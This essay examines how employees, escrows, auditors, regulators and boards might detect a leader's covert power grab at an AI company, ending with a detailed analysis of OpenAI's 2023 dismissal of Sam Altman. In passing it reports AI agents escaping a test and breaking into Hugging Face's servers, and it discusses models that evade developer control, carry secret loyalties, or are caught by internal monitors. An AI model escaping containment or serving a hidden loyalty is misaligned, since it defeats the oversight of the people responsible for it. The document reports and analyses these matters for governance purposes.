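According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger or violation to have a claim against retaliation under the new provision. Someone who honestly reports a sign that means little by itself could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that provision if the company identified them and retaliated.

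Nobody outside the companies knows how often these channels uncover anything. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what came of them. Such figures would give a rough false-alarm rate for reports. AIWI is also surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey, developed with Coventry University, covers the concerns employees might raise, how they evaluate them, and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report on it, but because people choose whether to take part, the answers may overrepresent those who are already worried.

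### Putting a question to outside experts

AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for employees who are unsure whether something should worry them. An employee submits a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information. AIWI and the employee choose suitable independent experts, AIWI sends them the question, and the employee receives their answers. An employee who is still worried can get help finding a lawyer.

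The administrator who found the unusual access could ask an expert who knows several companies, "How often do chief executives use new models without logging?" The question reveals no secrets, and the expert may have a better idea of the answer than anyone inside one of those companies. The answer would help estimate the sign's false-alarm rate.

Expert opinion adds no evidence about this particular company, however. If three experts find the access alarming, the employee still has only one sign, though with a better estimate of how strong it is. Three experts who all worry about power grabs may share blind spots. Removing identifying details can also remove important ones, such as the fact that the access began on the night an alert was closed.

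Third Opinion wouldn't necessarily connect the three employees either. When it launched, its rule was to delete conversation data within 21 days of a case closing. This protects the people who ask, but it might mean that nobody links a question asked in March to a related one asked in June. Keeping a coded record of which indicator each question concerned would help, but a court could demand that record or a hacker could steal it.

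### Reports that wait for a match

Being the first to report is dangerous, so people who would report second may all keep quiet. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed letting a person give a report to a trusted intermediary, who releases it only if someone else reports the same individual. They had sexual harassment particularly in mind, and the nonprofit Callisto has since run a matching system for students at American universities who report sexual assault.

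A single intermediary might leak the reports or give in to pressure. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes a cryptographic escrow that splits the job among several organisations with different interests. Unless a majority of them collude, they can't read a report or identify who filed it until enough matching reports exist. Each person who files a report chooses how many matches to require.

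Two matching reports are weaker evidence at an AI company than at a university. If two students independently name the same man, out of thousands, that is strong evidence. But nearly every report of a suspected power grab at a company would name the same few leaders, so almost any two would match.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 employees could notice something about the chief executive. Each has a 1% chance per year of filing a mistaken report at an honest company, and a 3% chance of filing a report at a company with a plot. An escrow that released the reports once it had two would do so within a year at 26% of honest companies and 80% of companies with a plot, a likelihood ratio of about 3. If it required five, the figures would be 0.3% and 18%, a ratio of about 53. Requiring five reports therefore gives much stronger evidence of a plot but misses most plots.

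Even the stricter rule assumes that people report independently. If five employees read the same newspaper article and filed reports repeating it, the escrow would release them as if they were five separate observations. The intermediary should ask each person what they saw for themselves and compare the filing dates with news coverage.

Requiring reports to describe the same event would reduce false matches, but it would also fail to match the three employees in the example, who each saw something different. A better design would have employees file coded indicators from a list drawn up in advance, and the escrow would release the reports once any three of a handful of selected indicators had appeared. This rule was the best compromise in the earlier example, with a ratio of 80. Nobody appears to have built such an escrow for AI companies.

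A plotter could test any escrow by filing a false report against themselves and seeing whether it matched. If the escrow introduces matched reporters to each other, the plotter would also learn who the others are. The escrow should instead send matches to someone else, such as a lawyer who represents the reporters. An employee with strong evidence, such as a written order to switch off monitoring, should not use an escrow, since the report might wait years for a match.

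### Auditors and regulators

Outside auditors are the best source of independent evidence, if the company lets them in, because they can read records that none of the reporters wrote. They can also look across compartments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that their report made the scale of the attack clearer, though the nonprofits called their investigation "brief".

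Laws can also require companies to report routinely on who has access to what. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report on unreleased models that would satisfy the laws of California, New York and the European Union. One half covers misbehaving AI and the other covers insiders, meaning employees or contractors who might misuse, steal or alter a model. The insider half would include the number of people at each level of access, the monitoring and logging arrangements, and records of security violations. The paper recommends sending this half to regulators confidentially, because its contents could help a malicious insider.

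If the count included executives, a regulator would see from such a report the permissions that OpenBrain's chief executive gathered, without any employee having to accuse anyone. The company writes the report and could falsify it, but a false report would at least put a plotter's deception in a document that somebody could later check against the logs.

Regulators are independent of the leaders and can combine evidence from several companies. But under California's SB 53, companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while employees take their warnings to the attorney general or a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the two state agencies work closely together. It also points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to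 act unless someone has broken the law. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office receives documents from developers and also runs a tool for whistleblowers, so one office can see both the company's account and the whistleblower's.

### What the law protects

An employee may see a worrying pattern but be unable to name a law that anyone has broken. Under the main laws and the leading American bill, the employee needs only a reasonable belief in a breach, not proof. The difficulty is that the belief must be about a kind of wrongdoing that the law or bill covers.

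| Law | Position in 2026 | Does it cover a worrying pattern that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Only for staff responsible for serious safety risks, and only for certain catastrophic dangers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill, not yet law in August | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | In force since 2 August | No, but it covers a reasonable suspicion that a breach is likely |

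SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk nearly excludes a power grab. The risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a quiet takeover of a company or a government might cause neither. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the second of these leaves out crimes that a human directs the model to commit, however large, so it would not cover a chief executive who directs a model to help seize power.

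A lawyer might argue that a model with a secret loyalty evades its developer's control, since the company as a whole never agreed to that loyalty. The company could answer that its chief executive speaks for the developer and that the model followed instructions. Courts don't seem to have considered the question.

Another part of SB 53 is more useful because it lets any employee report a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. If it promises to monitor internal use, a chief executive's unmonitored access might be a violation, and the administrator could report it without mentioning a plot. But SB 53 and New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, set no minimum standard for the framework, as Delaney and colleagues note, so a company that promises little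 can do a great deal without violating its framework.

The federal bill, the US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more. Employees and contractors could report any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double their lost wages. Employees could not sign these rights away. In June 2026 two senators offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by advocates of stronger protection.

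A power grab would certainly threaten national security, so the doubt is over whether the threat would count as "specific". Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a looming catastrophe under the same standard in other laws. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee with one ambiguous sign and a 5.7% suspicion would have a weak case, and one with three signs from separate sources would have a stronger one. So to get protection, employees would first have to combine their signs without it, which would be unsafe.

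The bill does little to help people combine what they have noticed. It protects reports to government, Congress, and people inside the company who have authority to deal with the problem. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. It usually would not protect asking a colleague in another team whether they have noticed anything similar either, unless the colleague could investigate. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends adding protection for people who report that a company has broken its own safety rules, which would help an employee who has found an unapproved exemption.

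An EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and it also protects people who report reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must also guard against insider threats, so hiding a chief executive's access might count as a breach, though that reading is untested. The directive probably does little for staff in San Francisco, where several leading developers are based.

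Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff at publicly traded companies if their report concerns securities or shareholder fraud. A chief executive who deceives the board about who controls a model may well be deceiving investors too.

### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

Two disputes over safety and security at OpenAI in 2026 show some of what can happen to employees' warnings, though neither is evidence of a power grab.

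The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The Straits Times, which republished the article, summarised OpenAI's response as a commitment to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

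The warning turned out to be about the right weakness. But executives at such a company probably receive many requests for more monitoring, and after a break-in journalists will look for the ones that proved justified. The clearer fault is that the decision stayed with people who had a release date to meet. Twenty Democratic members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had also left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from one of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

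At the end of October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on the records of the Hugging Face incident, flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. This is one successful detection, and the monitors' usefulness also depends on how often they flag harmless tests.

The other dispute began around the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan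 Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation while OpenAI was still working out its rules for such work. Balesni was negotiating an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to a news site.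 Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details.

Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. OpenAI replies that it still wants outside evaluators and agrees with the researchers' recommendations.

The dismissals alone do little to show whether OpenAI was silencing critics or responding to real leaks, because a company might dismiss people this way in either case. Better evidence would be the written policy on the day of each alleged breach, and how OpenAI treated employees who handled information the same way but had raised no concerns. The members of Congress asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

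Whichever account is true, the researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, outsiders can infer less from silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody speaks up at 60% of companies with a plot and at 10% of honest ones. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 and cuts the odds of a plot by more than half. If fear reduces both rates by two-thirds, the ratio rises to about 0.83, and silence lowers the odds by only about 17%.

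### A weekly council for weak signals

In August 2026 a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who led it from 2021 to 2025, called for something close to a national warning staff for AI. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) compares the recent incidents with the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. One memo had flagged a suspicious number of people at Arizona flight schools, and separate intelligence showed that two known members of Al Qaeda had entered the United States, but nobody connected these warnings in time.

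Under the proposal, the government would convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main developers and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, with the evidence for and against them and any gaps in that evidence. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and could order tests, convene an emergency response or go to the president. The former director thinks the government could do all this without a new agency or law.

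Listing the evidence against each scenario is a good safeguard, because a group that looks for the most dangerous scenario every week will always find one. The council should also record how likely it thinks each scenario is, so that somebody can check its estimates later.

The proposal is about misbehaving AI systems and would need changes to catch misbehaving leaders. The developers' representatives would probably answer to the people under suspicion, and would decide which incidents to bring. They would also have a reason to play down their own company's problems and stress a competitor's. Sending the warnings to a single official is another weakness, since Forethought's scenarios include coups by heads of state, and a president planning one could choose that official. A council meant to watch leaders would have to hear directly from whistleblowers and outside auditors, and send its assessment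 to Congress as well as the White House.

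## How OpenAI's board judged a pattern of conduct in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over conduct that they said had gone on for years, but he was reinstated within five days. The dismissal is the best-documented case of an AI developer's overseers acting on warning signs about a leader that had built up over time. Much of the detail is public because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company in 2024, and lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath.

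The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of a covert power grab. Perhaps the closest thing to an accusation about power is a text that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, sent Altman during the crisis. She told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi" (quoted in Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). She was summarising other people's views, and directors can think someone is the wrong person to control a powerful technology without suspecting him of plotting to seize it.

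### Five days in November

The board's six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.

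The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day.

According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced late on Sunday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. The board meanwhile replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too. The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

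### A series of incidents, each with an excuse

Toner explained the decision in May 2024 on an episode of The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said the board wasn't told in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She said Altman hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. She said that in October 2023, after she published a paper that OpenAI disliked, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

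One of the safety allegations is specific enough to check. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman always had a convenient excuse (Fortune, 2024). In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that included resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley also testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

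Some of the excuses are good. OpenAI's staff had treated ChatGPT as a low-key preview, and developers could already use the model underneath it. Altman testified that he held the startup fund temporarily because executives with OpenAI equity would have faced a tax problem, and he was the only one without any. He also said he never received money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

Toner argues that the incidents together left no room for the innocent explanations. That can be right, but it depends on how often Altman did keep the board informed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a candid but hurried chief executive leaves the board badly informed on 3% of matters, and an evasive one on 8%. Each lapse then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of evasiveness, and five independent lapses multiply to about 135. But each matter on which the board was properly informed is slight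 evidence of candour. If the five lapses came among 40 matters, the combined ratio is about 21. If they came among 100, it is about 0.9, so the record as a whole barely favours either explanation.

No director has published such a count. It would be hard to make, because directors can't count what nobody told them, and a lapse about safety should weigh more than one about office space.

### Sutskever's memo and where it came from

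The directors also had evidence from management. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

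Ilya Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the stories around them. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, said in 2024 that it had not fired Altman.

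OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo. He answered that it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. On one allegation, about GPT-4 Turbo and the company's safety board, he had thought he knew Altman's position, but now realised he had known it only second-hand. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

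Murati had first-hand knowledge of that episode. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports her testimony that a statement Altman had made to her was untrue. She had compared it with the account of Jason Kwon, another executive, and the two didn't match. Her testimony is much stronger evidence than rumour, though a mismatch alone could come from a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon.

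### How many sources there were

For most purposes the memo was one source, not the many separate signs its length suggested, so any doubt about Murati weakened nearly everything in it. Screenshots depend less on memory than accounts of conversations do, but someone still chose which ones to pass on.

The directors also had evidence from their own experience. Toner knew firsthand, not just through Murati, that the board had learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time but had no part in the dismissal, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about it, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she is the mother of several of Musk's children and his lawyers called her as a witness, but she agrees with Toner on this point.

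The board had perhaps two independent sources, which is much better than one. Toner says Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced the board's own, so the two weren't entirely separate by the end. Once directors had read the allegation that Altman was a habitual liar, they would probably have seen his older excuses differently.

Aversion to conflict, which falls short of deceit, could also explain many of the incidents. Murati testified that Altman told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what the lie was in one episode, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. A chief executive who hates conflict might do this to everybody, including directors, without planning to escape oversight, though it would still be a serious fault.

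### The review and the replies

Altman testified that on the day of his dismissal the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with them and believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

After Sam Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full findings. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith.

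According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the 17 November announcement accurately described the board's reasons for dismissing Altman. The board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. It moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. WilmerHale found that the board acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

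The finding about safety and Toner's account can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Toner lists misleading information about safety processes among her reasons, and a director may think a model is safe enough to sell and still object to being told that a committee had approved something it hadn't.

Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw the review. They had joined the board when Altman came back, and they recommended endorsing his return. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis complained that the firm never told the public what really happened. Without the full findings, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined and rejected every allegation, or confirmed some and judged them too minor to require dismissal.

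### Explanations that nobody tested

The table sets out four of the allegations. The innocent explanations come partly from Altman and partly from guesswork, and the checks are suggestions.

| Allegation | How the directors knew | Innocent explanation | A check that could have told them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice of ChatGPT's release | Their own experience | Staff thought the release was minor | What else management had told them in advance that year |
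| Undisclosed ownership of the startup fund | Their own discovery | A temporary arrangement for tax reasons | The fund's documents and Altman's disclosures |
| Wrong account of the GPT-4 approvals | Toner found out later | A mistake about which versions needed approval | The committee's records and Altman's notes |
| Contradictory messages to executives | Murati, mostly through Sutskever | A manager avoiding conflict | Separate interviews with the executives concerned |

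The directors didn't ask around because, according to Toner, they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. If they were right, interviewing half a dozen executives would have let him stop them before they could act. But this reasoning is hard to disprove, because it treats the suspect's likely defence as a further sign of guilt. It also doesn't apply to the committee's records or the fund's documents, which a director could have requested for routine reasons. Nor does it explain why they didn't hear Altman's side on 17 November, after they had voted and he could no longer stop them.

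Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The board did face some time pressure, because Altman was, by Toner's account, already trying to remove her, and losing one vote could have ended the majority.

### What the directors had written down

Nothing on the public record suggests that the directors agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence of bad faith or how much would justify dismissal. Grabo's lists of indicators are drawn up in advance, but Sutskever built his file while he was already considering removal. He said in court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Someone who collects material against a manager for a year will end up with a thick file whether or not the manager is dishonest.

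In September 2022, Murati wrote down her complaints and apparently gave them to Altman. In the passages that Field quotes, she describes constant panic and shifting priorities, and asks him to bring concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. She doesn't call him a liar there, and she testified in 2026 that her concerns were "completely management related". Yet Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The note is a useful check on both accounts because neither of them could revise it after the crisis.

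### Steps short of dismissal

A board that can't trust its chief executive has several options before dismissing him. The directors could have required written notice of major releases, had the safety committee report to them directly, or asked for a full declaration of Altman's outside interests. They could have hired a law firm in October instead of leaving that to their successors in December. They could also have put Altman on leave while the firm worked, though that would probably have frightened staff and investors too.

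The new board adopted some measures of this kind in March 2024, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. They would have suited a board that strongly suspected Altman but had weak evidence, because they apply whether or not the suspicion is correct. Toner could fairly answer that disclosure rules depend on the honesty of the person disclosing.

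The directors also badly underestimated the disruption that dismissing Altman would cause. WilmerHale found that they had expected it to ease the company's internal problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. In setting their alarm threshold, the directors gave far too little weight to the harm of being wrong, which would have been a mistake even if every allegation was true.

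### Why the employees wanted Altman back

Most of the more than 750 people who signed the letter backing Altman had seen almost none of the evidence, so their signatures were not an informed verdict on his conduct. The board had given them one vague sentence of explanation, and they knew he had just led the company through its greatest success. Shear himself threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

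Murati was the person best placed to tell employees more. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with directors had contributed to the decision. Murati's explanation is that the company was close to falling apart and that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent. Both accounts may be accurate. Employees saw a trusted executive sign the letter against the board without learning that she had supplied much of the board's case.

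Most employees would probably have signed the letter demanding Altman's return whether or not they thought he was honest, so the letter has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question of his candour. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, many employees had a financial stake in the company, and Microsoft was offering them all jobs. Someone could also sign while thinking Altman dishonest. Sutskever signed a few days after voting to dismiss him, and in 2026 he still confirmed what he had written in the memo.

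### What the lawsuit settled

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a moneymaking business. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the allegations themselves (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

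The trial therefore produced much testimony about the dismissal but no ruling on it. Altman's return doesn't settle the matter either, because he returned when the staff and Microsoft had more power than the board. The accusation could have collapsed in this way if it was false, or if it was true but the board explained it badly. Sutskever's regret shows that he came to think the dismissal was a mistake, but he could have thought so without believing that Altman had been candid.

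### The case for the board and the case against

The directors' defenders can point out that the board only needed to know whether it could rely on Altman's word, not to prove a plot or even a deliberate lie. The directors had firsthand evidence of whether they could rely on him. A board that gets most of its information from the chief executive can't supervise a chief executive it doesn't believe. Misleading a board is presumably far more common than securities fraud, let alone a power grab, so less evidence is enough to make it likely. The three independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, and one of the four who voted was a co-founder who had worked with Altman since 2015. Murati testified that the problems continued after Altman came back.

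However, the directors fired Altman on the basis of a file that came mostly from one colleague. They did not hear his answer or, as far as Sutskever knew, speak to the witnesses it named. Sutskever, who compiled the file, had wanted Altman out for a year. When employees asked for reasons, the board was not willing to show them anything. Critics also point to the weekend after the dismissal, when the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled Toner as the most supportive. Toner testified that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). The talks began after the vote, so they are weak evidence of a motive for it. The most serious criticism concerns the result. Three of the four directors lost their seats, and anyone at OpenAI who later doubted a chief executive had seen that this could happen to directors who acted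 on their doubts.

The public evidence supports the board's loss of trust in Altman better than it supports his dismissal. The board had two fairly separate sources and at least two discrepancies that somebody had checked, which was enough to stop taking his word and start a formal inquiry. It was not enough to dismiss him without one, unless the directors were right that he would have stopped it, and nobody can now test that. Other points can still be checked, because OpenAI's records should show which GPT-4 enhancements the committee approved, what Altman told the board about them, and whether GPT-4 Turbo ever went to the safety board.
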